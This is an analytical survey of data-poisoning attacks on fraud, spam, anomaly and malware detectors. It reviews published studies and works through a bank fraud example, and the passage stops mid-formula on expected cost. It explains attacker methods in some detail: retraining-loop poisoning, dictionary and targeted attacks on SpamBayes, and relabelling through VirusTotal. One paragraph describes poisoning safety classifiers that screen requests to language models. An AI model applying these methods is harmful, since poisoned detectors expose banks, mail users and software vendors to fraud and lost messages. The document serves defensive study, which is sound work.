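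The gift-card thief carries out a subpopulation attack, which falls between causing errors in general and causing an error on one chosen case. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines the aim of such an attack as the lowest possible accuracy on one group of cases with no effect on predictions outside it. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) and showed that these attacks work on a variety of datasets and models. They also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence against them is possible.

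Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that a targeted attack on a two-class detector always means causing a false positive or a false negative. They add that the attacker also wants to keep the detector's overall performance close to its original level so that its owner doesn't become suspicious. The more accurate the detector was originally, the smaller the drop an attacker can cause without raising suspicion.

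### How much damage optimised attacks cause

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised the test error of a linear spam filter from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data, even though the training process discarded records that looked anomalous. They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights, which limits the influence of any one record, can make a model more vulnerable, because the model then cannot fit the few poisoned records without changing its other predictions. The simulated attacker had great advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the training method and the test set. The attacker aimed to raise overall test error, so the 24% could be mainly lost legitimate mail or mainly delivered spam, which affect users very differently.

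In a November 2026 study, Moreira Costa and colleagues attacked logistic regression models trained on eight public datasets, adding poisoned records equal to 5% to 20% of the training set. The poisoned records were split evenly between the two labels, and the attack chose only their features. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, adding 69 records to a training set of 1,380 reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points, and adding more made little further difference. On a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, accuracy fell by 13 points with 5% poison and by 29 with 20%. On a breast-cancer dataset, it fell by only 1.4 points with 5% and by 10 with 20%.

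These figures come from attacks that may not be the worst possible. Moreira Costa and colleagues tried to find the true maximum damage with a global solver and a new version of the equations. None of the 128 runs proved a maximum within the one-hour limit, although the new version narrowed the range in which it can lie. But a real attacker might do less damage than these figures show, because the tested attacks could use combinations of features that no real email or banknote would have.

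The study classified cases at a threshold of 50%, which may hide changes that would matter to a bank. On Spambase, the attack was maximising the model's training error on clean records. That error kept rising, from about 908 to 998, as the poison increased from 5% to 20%, while accuracy stayed almost the same. The model's probabilities were still changing, and although this changed few verdicts at 50%, it might well have changed verdicts at a threshold of 4.8%.

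### Attacks on a single case

Changing a few training records can be enough to change how a model classifies one chosen case. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label flips that would let a linear classifier fit the altered training data and misclassify a chosen test case. Flipping two of about 1,400 training labels was enough to have one handwritten zero classified as a four. For nearly 60% of the test cases in a census dataset, it was enough to flip roughly 3% of the 80,000 or so training labels. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so most of these numbers are upper limits.

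However, ordinary training may not find a suitable classifier even when one exists. When Gupta and colleagues retrained models on the altered labels, the models misclassified the chosen case only 33% of the time on the census data and 17% of the time on the digits. The figure was above 95% on several text datasets, but the attack typically had to flip 16% to 25% of the labels on those datasets.

Poisoning can make a model misclassify some cases much more easily than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 attacks on an image classifier, each of which altered 1% of the training images too slightly for people to notice and left their labels unchanged. The average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the attacks worked in all eight trials, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time. The easiest targets were images that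 the clean model had classified inconsistently during training, where attacks succeeded 94% of the time. For images that it had classified reliably, the success rate was as low as 47%, depending on which wrong class the attacker wanted.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far a model is from a given error by finding the smallest single training step that would produce it. In the gift-card example, this distance corresponds to the gap between −2 and −3. A fraud that the bank barely catches is therefore easier to hide than one with log-odds of +2, and an honest payment just below the threshold is easier to block than a very ordinary one.

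### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

A detector's accuracy is the average of its success rates on each class, weighted by the size of the class. For a fraud detector,

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR).

If an attack makes a model worse at classifying only one class, overall accuracy can fall by no more than that class's share of the test data. The bank's detector catches 58% of frauds, and frauds are 1% of payments, so missing every fraud would lower accuracy by 0.58 percentage points. When the thief hides gift-card fraud, accuracy actually rises by nearly 0.4 points, because the bank misses 600 more frauds but raises 4,400 fewer false alarms.

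*Poisoned Acoustics*, the vehicle-sound study, states this bound. It used roughly 9,600 clips recorded at road junctions in Melbourne, of which about 84% were cars and only 2.7% were trucks. Relabelling 48 clips made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, compared with almost none before, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The unchanged accuracy is partly luck. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, missing 96% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean network had already mistaken many trucks for something other than cars, or random variation between training runs offset the drop. The network was also only about three points more accurate than a program that always output "car", so accuracy was a poor measure even without an attack.

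The 48 flipped clips were about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set, so 48 flips may not be enough to ruin a class in a larger dataset. The reported percentages fit a test set of 39 trucks, and the study used one small network and three training runs at each dose. It also lists a test with 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained, so that result can't be right as described. The bound is simple arithmetic, so none of this affects it.

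Other evidence does suggest that small classes are easier to attack. *RPP* (2026) tested backdoor attacks, in which poisoned records train a model to give the wrong answer whenever a hidden marker is present. On images of handwritten digits, these attacks worked better when the classes differed in size, even with the same share of poisoned records.

Measures that give small classes more weight than accuracy does show more of the damage. Moreira Costa and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the true classes. In a dataset of US colleges, where 73% of cases belong to one class, a poisoning rate of 15% lowered accuracy by 18.5 points but reduced the coefficient by 0.78, to almost zero. The choice of measure matters less when classes are similar in size. In Khan and Abusaqer's random-flip experiments,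 the largest losses in macro-F1, which counts every class equally, were almost the same as the losses in accuracy.

The bound depends on the mix of cases in the test data. If the bank tested its detector on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, missing every fraud would lower accuracy by up to 29 points, which would be hard to overlook. But a balanced test might not expose an attack on a small group within a class. If the thief targeted a type of payment that accounted for 50 of the bank's 10,000 frauds, missing all 50 would raise the FNR by at most half a point, so the bank has to monitor groups of payments as well as the two classes.

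## Poisoning that causes missed detections

A thief may be able to make a bank's fraud detector miss frauds without changing any labels. If the bank retrains the detector on its own past decisions, a fraud that gets through is labeled as a legitimate payment, and the next version of the model trains on that wrong label.

### The retraining loop

In the earlier train ticket example, 18 of the bank's 1,000 ticket records are frauds, and the bank lets ticket purchases through. A thief then buys 100 tickets with stolen cards. If the bank learned that all 100 purchases were frauds, 118 of its 1,100 records would be frauds, or 10.7%, and the retrained model would flag ticket purchases. If no cardholder complains, the bank stores all 100 as honest, and the model's estimate falls from 1.8% to 1.6%. At least 35 of the 100 cardholders would have to report the theft for the estimate to reach the 4.8%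 threshold.

By themselves, the false labels change the model only slightly, because they barely differ from its existing estimates. A fraud gets past the bank only if the model gives it a probability below 4.8%, so the label "legitimate" differs from the estimate by less than 0.048. The correct label would have differed by more than 0.95, about 20 times as much, and would have pushed the estimate up instead of down. At a low threshold, most of the loop's damage therefore comes from the missing fraud labels.

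A missed fraud that is labeled legitimate can make the model slightly more tolerant of similar payments at each retraining, and the thief can then try slightly bolder frauds. This effect is stronger in detectors with higher thresholds. At a threshold of 50%, a fraud can get through even if the model gives it a 49% probability of being fraud, and its false label then shifts the model about ten times as much as it could at a threshold of 4.8%.

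### The Milan experiments

In 2023, Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano simulated such an attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, using two sets of transfers from an Italian bank, about 588,000 from 2012–13 and 476,000 from 2014–15. The legitimate transfers were real, but most of the frauds, which made up about 1% of each set, were synthetic.

The researchers attacked six detectors trained on the later set. Five were a logistic regression, an SVM, a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees). The sixth, an active learning system, combined the random forest with a neural network that flags unusual payments. Before the attack, the detectors had a recall of 90% to 94% and an FPR of 4.4% to 9.4%. The FPR was this high because the researchers had tuned the detectors with a cost metric that weighted missed frauds far more heavily than false alarms.

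The simulated attacker could make transfers from thirty customers' accounts for two months, but had no control over the bank's labels. The attacker imitated each customer's habits and submitted only frauds that a stand-in model, trained to resemble the bank's detector, classified as legitimate. If the real detector also classified a fraud as legitimate, it went into the bank's training data as an honest payment. The bank retrained the detector every week or every two weeks, and the attacker then tried to steal more. If the detector flagged even one fraud, the bank froze that customer's account, which ended the attack on that customer.

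Paladini and colleagues gave the attacker three levels of knowledge about the detector. With no knowledge, the attacker had only some of the victims' past payments and trained the stand-in on the bank's older data. With partial knowledge, the attacker also knew which features the detector used and when it retrained. With full knowledge, the stand-in was an exact copy of the detector. At each level, the attacker tried three strategies, from cautious to greedy. For each level, the table shows the range of total thefts from all thirty victims across the three strategies, with the detector retrained every two weeks. Each total is an average of three runs.

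| Detector | FPR before attack | Stolen with no knowledge (thousand euros) | With partial knowledge | With full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 47–63 | 51–60 | 213–328 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 42–65 | 65–105 | 265–347 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 147–265 | 117–190 | 363–468 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 231–300 | 188–388 | 362–871 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 218–309 | 253–310 | 461–555 |
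| SVM | 4.4% | 187–350 | 206–305 | 836–1,029 |

With limited knowledge, the attacker stole between 41,995 and 388,342 euros, or roughly 1,400 to 12,900 euros per victim. The detectors eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims, often after the attacker had taken some of their money. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule did not consistently help the attacker, who stole less with that knowledge than without it when the detector was XGBoost.

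With full knowledge, the attacker stole up to 1,029,231 euros and the detectors caught none of the frauds. The zero detection rate follows from the set-up, since an attacker with an exact copy of the detector can hold back every fraud that it would flag. The amounts stolen are more informative, because they show how much an attacker could take through frauds that each detector classified as normal.

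The random forest was much harder to exploit than the SVM. Against a greedy attacker with no knowledge, losses were 65,107 euros with the forest and 349,876 with the SVM. The forest eventually protected 91% of the victims, and the SVM only 57%. The frauds that the SVM did catch, it caught sooner, after a median of 4.5 days compared with 10.3 for the forest. Customers whose first frauds got past the SVM probably tended to stay exposed. When the greedy attacker had full knowledge, 22% of the frauds it designed were good enough to pass the SVM, but only 2% the forest.

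Paladini and colleagues attribute the largest losses to "shallower" models, in which they include the SVM, logistic regression and the neural network, but they add that the choice of features and settings may matter too. The random forest also flagged far more legitimate payments than the SVM did, and the two detectors with the most false alarms had the smallest losses. Some of the forest's advantage may therefore come from its operating point on the ROC curve.

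*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022), a master's thesis from the same university, supports this reading. Ventura attacked eight detectors on data from the same bank. With full knowledge and weekly retraining, the attacker stole 5.6 million euros from domestic customers protected by the SVM, which had an FPR of 17.7%. This was the smallest loss of the eight. The attacker stole 8.7 million from those protected by the random forest, which had an FPR of 1.5%, and 10.6 million from those protected by the most accurate detector, which had a recall of 99.5% and an FPR of 0.9%. The pattern did not hold for foreign customers, whose losses were smallest with logistic regression. A fair comparison would first set all the detectors to the same FPR.

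### How much of the theft comes from retraining

An attacker who can imitate customers well could steal money even if the detector were never retrained. Paladini and colleagues report no run without retraining, so their results combine the effects of evasion and poisoning. The thefts grew by 21% to 128% a week on average, but the attacker followed strategies that raised the sum each time, so growth alone doesn't show that the model had become more tolerant.

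Paladini and colleagues found no substantial overall difference in the bank's losses between weekly retraining and retraining every two weeks. This suggests that retraining did not cause most of the losses, because they would otherwise have been higher under the weekly schedule. The exception was the neural network, where an attacker with full knowledge stole 729,000 to 914,000 euros under weekly retraining, compared with 461,000 to 555,000 euros under the slower schedule.

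In Ventura's full-knowledge runs, domestic customers lost about four to six times as much with weekly retraining as with less frequent retraining. But the attacker also struck after every retraining, so weekly retraining allowed about eight rounds of theft instead of four. If the amount stolen grows by a factor g each round, the total over eight rounds is 1 + g⁴ times the total over four. Growth of 30% to 50% per round would therefore multiply the theft by about four to six even if the model never changed.

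The Milan study also used very few poisoned records. Its poisoning rates work out at 55 to 114 successful frauds per run, among some 476,000 transfers, when the attacker had limited knowledge. If those frauds had been spread evenly, hiding 114 out of about 5,000 would have raised a threshold of 4.8% only to 4.9%. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) doubt that poisoning is practical in this field, because payment systems process so many transactions every day that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough to affect training. One of the authors works at Worldline, a payments company.

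Total volume is a poor guide if the thief concentrates the poison on one rare kind of payment, as in the gift-card example. But the Milan results don't show that 114 records were enough.

A successful fraud could also have helped the next one by changing the customer's history. The Milan detectors scored each transfer partly on this history, such as the number and size of recent payments and whether the recipient was new. The history excluded known frauds, but a fraud that got through counted as normal behaviour. A larger transfer a week later would then look less unusual, even with a frozen model. The limited-knowledge runs averaged two to four successful frauds per victim, which could plausibly change one customer's history a lot while hardly affecting a model trained on data from the whole bank.

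*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of retraining. The researchers used automatic tools to disguise Windows malware and set some of the disguised files aside for testing. A detector trained on clean data missed 26.1% of these test files. After the researchers replaced 0.5% of the training data with other disguised malware labelled as harmless, the retrained detector missed 92.8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.996 on ordinary files, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

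Retraining on disguised malware made the detector better at catching it when at most 10% of the added files had the wrong label, and worse when 20% or more did. On a second, more varied dataset, the turning point was closer to 30%. Retraining will therefore improve a detector that catches most disguised cases and stores them with the right label, but worsen one that misses many. In the Milan study's limited-knowledge runs, 49% to 83% of the submitted frauds got through, although the turning point for payments may be quite different.

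Košťál and Jureček assigned the wrong labels themselves instead of taking them from a detector's mistakes. The jump to 92.8% also comes from a dataset of only 17 malware families, with many similar files. On the more varied dataset, the detector missed 72.9% of the disguised files before any poisoning. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) uses the same later samples for both kinds of attack, which makes the attacks easier to compare. But it assumes that no sample can enter the training data with a wrong label, so it does not test the retraining loop.

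### Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what normal behaviour looks like, rather than learning from examples of attacks, and flags whatever departs from it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, point out that this invites attackers to manipulate the training data so that the model misses their later attacks. According to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which cites Kloft and Laskov (2010) among others, early research on poisoning dealt only with simple anomaly detectors.

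Suppose a detector watches the hourly traffic on a network link. Honest traffic averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the detector flags any hour that is more than 30 units from the average. Each week it recalculates the average from the hours it accepted. An attacker adds junk traffic to bring 10% of those hours to just under the upper limit of 130. This raises the average to 103 in the first week and the upper limit to 133, so the attacker can add slightly more traffic the next week. But the honest hours still average 100, so the detector's average levels off at about 103.3. If the attacker controls a share q of the hours, the average can rise by about 30 × q / (1 − q), as long as the detector still accepts nearly all honest hours.

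An attacker who controls a larger share of the records can raise the average further, but the lower limit rises with it, and the detector starts to flag honest hours as too quiet. A rise of 20 units, which would require control of nearly 40% of the records, would push the FPR from 0.3% to 16%. An operator who investigated whenever the FPR passed 1% would stop the attack before the average had risen by 7 units. A cap on visible false alarms therefore limits how far an attacker can shift the detector towards missed detections.

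This protection disappears if the detector also learns how widely traffic varies. Suppose it sets its limits three standard deviations from the average and recalculates both figures each week. The attacker's busy hours now increase the standard deviation as well as the average, so the two limits move apart and false alarms become rarer. The upper limit settles at about

100 + 30 / √(1 − 10q).

With 5% of the records, the attacker can raise it from 130 to 142, and with 9%, to 195. With 10% or more, it keeps rising, so the attacker could eventually make any amount of traffic look normal. The operator would see fewer alarms and might think the detector was improving.

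Rubinstein and colleagues studied a network attack detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the main patterns in which traffic on many links rises and falls together, and the detector flags traffic that doesn't fit them. If an attacker makes the traffic along one route vary enough, that variation becomes one of the main patterns, and a later attack along the same route no longer stands out.

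The attacker doesn't need much junk traffic. On clean data, a PCA detector missed 4% of attacks. Junk that increased traffic on the links along the chosen route by an average of 4% could double that rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. A slower attack, in which the volume grew by 5% a week over three weeks, gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. Using more principal components did not help.

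### False reports to spam filters

Spammers can supply wrong labels directly by reporting their own messages as "not spam". Bursztein (2018) calls this "model skewing" and says it is the most common form of poisoning his team at Google sees. He counted four large attempts of this kind against Gmail in the winter of 2017–18. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, had already studied fraudulent "not spam" reports in web mail, where spammers used bots to control large numbers of compromised accounts.

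It is hard to judge how well these attacks worked without a figure for how far the Gmail filter moved. The formula for evenly spread errors suggests that a filter is more vulnerable if it needs more confidence to block a message. A filter that blocks only messages it considers at least 90% likely to be spam would let a whole category of spam through once more than 10% of that category had the wrong label. For a detector with the bank's low threshold, the figure is about 95%.

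An experiment on text messages found much smaller effects, though it tested the opposite kind of false report. For *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 76,600 spam messages that people had posted on Twitter and Weibo, and trained a language model to detect such spam. Their simulated attacker posted harmless texts and reported them as spam. Because the real reports came from nearly 61,000 accounts, the researchers assumed that an attacker with a few hundred accounts could supply at most 5% of the spam examples. At that level, recall fell from 99.5% to 97.9%, and the FPR fell from 7.5% to 6.8%.

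Li and colleagues call this a minor impact. It is small in absolute terms, but the share of spam that the filter missed more than quadrupled, from 0.47% to 2.07%. It is less clear that the poison caused the rise. False spam labels should make a filter flag more messages and so increase its recall. Most of the drop in recall also appeared when only 1% of the spam examples were false, and the drop hardly grew between 1% and 45%, which looks more like variation between training runs than the effect of adding more poison. The harmless texts labeled as spam were ordinary tweets, and the model may simply have learned to treat tweets as a separate kind of spam.

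The experiment therefore provides little evidence about false "not spam" reports. Li and colleagues left them out because the harmless training messages would come from users' own phones, and controlling many phones is expensive. Spammers had overcome a similar obstacle in web mail by taking over other people's accounts.

The filter moved in the expected direction only when half of the spam examples were false. Recall then rose to 99.7%, and the false positive rate jumped to 25.8%.

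## Poisoning that causes false alarms

False alarms can serve an attacker even though, unlike missed detections, they don't let a theft through. An attacker may use them to hurt a competitor: *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) describes a company that is bidding for a contract and wants the customer's spam filter to hide the rival bids. An attacker may also want to make a detector so unreliable that people stop using it, as when a spammer's victim switches off the filter. Or the attacker may hope that the operator will respond to many false alarms by raising the decision threshold, which lets more real harm through.

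Some papers use "false positive" for the opposite error. In *Curie*, Laishram and Phoha (2016) study systems that check a user's identity, where a "positive" is a person the system accepts. An attack that raises such a system's false positive rate lets in more intruders, each of whom a fraud investigator would call a missed detection.

### From false alarms to missed detections

The bank example shows how a rise in the FPR can lead to a rise in the FNR. If the attacker again makes the detector flag 20,000 train ticket purchases, 360 of them fraudulent, but doesn't carry out the gift card attack, false alarms rise by 19,640, from 35,640 to 55,280. The detector also catches 360 frauds that it used to miss, so at this stage the bank loses less to fraud than before the attack, but more honest customers have their ticket purchases flagged.

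Now suppose the bank can handle only the original 35,640 false alarms, so it raises the threshold to get back to that number. If the ticket purchases still score above the new threshold, they account for 19,640 of the false alarms, which leaves 16,000 for all other payments. To stay within that limit, the bank has to raise the threshold to about 9%. The detector then catches about 4,800 frauds, 1,000 fewer than before the attack.

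| Stage | Threshold | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 4.8% | 3.6% | 42% |
| After the poisoning | 4.8% | 5.6% | 38% |
| After the bank raises the threshold | 9.0% | 3.6% | 52% |

The FPR is back where it started, but the bank still blocks every honest ticket buyer, and it misses more than half of all frauds. A bank that tracked only false alarms would think it had solved the problem. If the bank had noticed that the extra alarms were all for train tickets, it could have set a separate rule for tickets and left the threshold alone.

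The FNR is higher here because the attacker concentrated the poison on one type of payment, which damaged the model's ranking. When label errors are spread evenly, raising the threshold restores both error rates, as raising it to 8.6% did when 4% of honest payments were falsely labeled as fraud. But the attacker may later stop, and the bank may retrain on clean records without lowering the threshold. At 8.6%, a clean detector has an FPR of 1.7% and an FNR of 55%. Few customers would complain about blocked payments, so the bank would have little reason to recheck the threshold.

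*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same motive for attacks on safety classifiers, which screen the requests that people send to language models. An operator can't deploy a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests, and may raise its threshold even though it will then catch fewer harmful ones. The paper reports that poisoning 1% of such a classifier's training data can push either its FPR or its FNR above 95% on some kinds of request.

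### How the SpamBayes attacks work

Nelson and colleagues tested such attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that had more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write the text of some of these messages but has little control over their headers, and the organisation labels all the attacker's messages as spam.

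Those labels are correct, because the messages really are spam. The attack works because the messages also contain words that people use in ordinary mail. Similarly, in the earlier train ticket example, 100 correctly reported frauds would have made the bank flag honest ticket purchases.

SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). If a share s of the spam in the training data contains the word, and a share h of the legitimate mail does, the raw score is

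s / (s + h).

Suppose the filter has trained on 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. The word "meeting" appears in 50 of the legitimate messages (10%) and five of the spam messages (1%), so its raw score is 0.01/0.11, or 0.09. If an attacker adds ten spam messages containing "meeting", the word appears in 15 of 510 spam messages (2.9%) and its score rises to 0.23, which makes it a weaker sign of legitimate mail, but still a sign of it.

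Rarer words change much more. A colleague's surname might appear in two legitimate messages and no spam, which gives it a raw score of 0. After the same ten attack messages, it appears in 2% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, and its score is 0.83. Ordinary messages contain many words that the filter has seen only a few times, and the attack can turn all of them into signs of spam. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, but ten extra messages are enough to outweigh most of that.)

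To classify a message, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the message's most informative words into a single score. By default, it delivers messages that score up to 0.15, treats those above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest "unsure". Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider a legitimate message marked "unsure" nearly as bad as a false alarm, because the user has to go looking for it.

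### Results with 1% of the training mail poisoned

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put a whole dictionary into each message. Barreno and colleagues tested this with training sets of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, so 1% contamination meant roughly ten attack messages. They compared attacks using an English dictionary, the 90,000 most common words in posts on Usenet (an early system of online discussion groups), and, as an idealised case, every possible word.

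| Words in the attack messages | Legitimate mail delivered | Legitimate mail marked "unsure" | Legitimate mail sent to spam | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The Usenet list did twice as much damage as the dictionary by the strictest measure, mail sent to spam, although it has about 9,000 fewer words. It includes slang and common misspellings that people use in real email but a dictionary leaves out. No real attacker could include every possible word, so the last row is an upper limit for this kind of attack.

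The filter also caught more spam after each attack, because spam also contains ordinary words, whose scores had risen. A company that judged its filter by the share of spam it caught would see an improvement from 80% to 98% or more. Users would see less spam and might take some time to notice that they were losing real mail, which usually matters more to them.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages, and each attack message contained an entire word list. In a larger test with 10,000 clean messages, Nelson and colleagues calculated that 204 attack messages, or 2% of the total, contained seven times as many words as all the clean messages combined. Since each attack message had nearly 100,000 words, the average clean message would have had just under 300. A limit on the length of training messages would have stopped this version of the attack, although an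 attacker could spread the words over many shorter messages.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defense in which the filter sets new thresholds after the attack, using half of the training messages to test them. With the new thresholds, the filter never sent legitimate mail to spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the messages. Users would have had to sort that spam by hand, so they would have lost most of the benefit of having a filter. The experiment was preliminary, and its rule for choosing thresholds allowed a wide "unsure" range, so other thresholds might have separated the two kinds of mail better.

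### Blocking one particular message

The company that wants to hide a rival's bid can guess some of the words in the bid, such as the names of the rival's products and employees, and put only those in its attack messages instead of a dictionary. Barreno and colleagues simulated 35 such attacks, again with 1% of the training messages poisoned, and varied the share of the target's words that the attacker guessed correctly.

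| Share of words guessed | Target delivered | Target marked "unsure" | Target sent to spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email kept it out of the inbox in 70% of cases, assuming the email program files unsure messages separately. Getting it into the spam folder required guessing far more of the words. When the attacker guessed half of them, SpamBayes marked most targets as unsure, because it gives a score near 0.5 to messages with strong signs of both spam and legitimate mail.

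Words the attacker fails to guess do little to protect the message. Their scores fall slightly, because the attack messages increase the total amount of spam without containing those words. If "meeting" were one of them, its raw score would drop only from 0.091 to 0.089, whereas the score of a word the attacker guessed could rise by 0.1 or 0.8.

Nelson and colleagues had earlier reported a weaker effect. When they added 100 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and let the attacker guess half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time, compared with 94% in the later test. The 32% may count only targets sent to spam, which would make it much closer to the later test's 23%. The earlier experiments also used only 20 target messages, so chance could explain some of the difference.

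The attack on a single message is harder to notice than the dictionary attack because it needs far fewer words and barely affects the rest of the user's mail. It is also much harder to filter out of the training data. The spam filter's overall false positive rate would hardly change, even if the blocked message mattered more to the victim than all the others that week.

### False alarms among antivirus companies

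Antivirus companies share suspicious files and their verdicts on them, often through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. If one company wrongly calls a file malicious, others may copy the mistake. In 2010, Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, publicised an experiment in which it had deliberately marked harmless files as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging all ten files, according to Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals*, from August 2015. But Kaspersky Lab (2015) says it uploaded 20 files, and describes the experiment as a one-time attempt to draw attention to such copying.

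Two former Kaspersky Lab employees, who asked to remain anonymous, also told Reuters that for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013, the company had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals that he thought were copying his software. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

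Kaspersky Lab denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Two weeks later, Reuters published more material, including a 2009 email in which Eugene Kaspersky apparently wrote of AVG that he wanted "to smack them with their falses" (quoted in The Moscow Times, *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to Rub Out Rival, E-mail Shows*). Kaspersky Lab (2015) responded that the emails "may not be legitimate" and repeated its denial.

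Nobody disputes that someone was causing false alarms at the time. Microsoft's head of antimalware research told Reuters that in March 2013 the company's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer software because it closely resembled a file Microsoft had already ruled malicious. Someone had made that file by adding bad code to a legitimate one. His team later found thousands of other good files altered the same way. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident.

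Kaspersky Lab says it was a victim too. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) writes that in November 2012 his company's products flagged the gaming platform Steam's software and two other legitimate programs after an unknown party spread altered copies of them. Antivirus companies met privately in 2013 to discuss the attacks but did not find out who was responsible. By his account, some participants suspected a rival antivirus company. Others thought a malware author might be studying the products to evade them, in which case the false alarms would have been a by-product of an attempt to cause missed detections.

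Boris Sharov, the head of Kaspersky Lab's main Russian competitor, Dr.Web, was not convinced by the sabotage claim either. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had run a similar test, sending slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and stating that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files anyway, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov argued that companies that analyse every file themselves cannot be fooled in this way.

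These incidents involved automatic comparison with databases of known malware, and it is unclear from the accounts how much of this used machine learning. But a detector trained on labels from antivirus products would learn the same mistakes.

### A malware study that tested both kinds of error

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested that possibility in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026). Developers often train malware detectors on files that antivirus products have labeled. Those products rely heavily on specific patterns in a file, while a learned detector usually judges its broader characteristics. A small change can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while the file still looks almost the same to the detector. If the altered file enters the training data with its new label, the detector learns to misclassify the original file as well.

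The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and used 13 antivirus products to label altered versions of them. They counted a file as harmless only if all 13 products labeled it harmless. They trained eight different detectors on about 170,000 ordinary files plus the altered ones. Before the attack, all eight had classified every target correctly.

| Poison per target | Malicious targets missed | Harmless targets flagged | Average |
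|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% of training files | 54% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.015% | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| 0.06% | 97% | 88% | 92% |

The attack caused false alarms slightly more often than missed detections at the smallest dose, but missed detections clearly more often at the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that reversing the verdict on a harmless file across many antivirus products takes larger changes, which make the altered file less like the original. When they used labels from Microsoft Defender alone, the success rates at the largest dose were almost equal, at 98% for malicious targets and 97% for harmless ones.

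The researchers poisoned the data for all 60 targets at once, so at the largest dose about 3.7% of the training files were poisoned. An attacker with one target may still need only the 0.06%. In separate tests, they targeted one malicious program, the WannaCry ransomware, and one harmless program, the main scanning process of Kaspersky's antivirus software. At that dose, all eight detectors misclassified both.

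Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The detectors' average F1 score was 97.43% without poison and never fell by more than 0.15 points. The test set contained about 48,000 files, so misclassifying 60 would lower the score by only about 0.12 points. But the maker of one of the harmless programs cares about the FPR for its own product, which could rise from zero to 100%.

Results from VirusTotal suggest that false alarms are easier to cause in practice than missed malware. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless files and 30 altered malicious ones. The average number of antivirus products that flagged a harmless file rose from 0 to 25.9. Developers commonly treat a file as malicious if about ten products flag it, so many of these files could enter training data with the wrong label. For the malicious files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too high for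 a developer to label them harmless. An attacker needs only about ten products to flag a harmless file, but nearly all of them to miss a malicious one.

The success rates also depend on developers collecting the attacker's files. Yang and colleagues placed the files in the training data themselves, but a developer who discarded near-duplicates or checked where files came from might have kept many of them out.

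## How error rates turn into expected cost

The errors of a detector cost its operator

expected cost = c_FP × harmless cases × FPR + c_FN × harmful cases × FNR,

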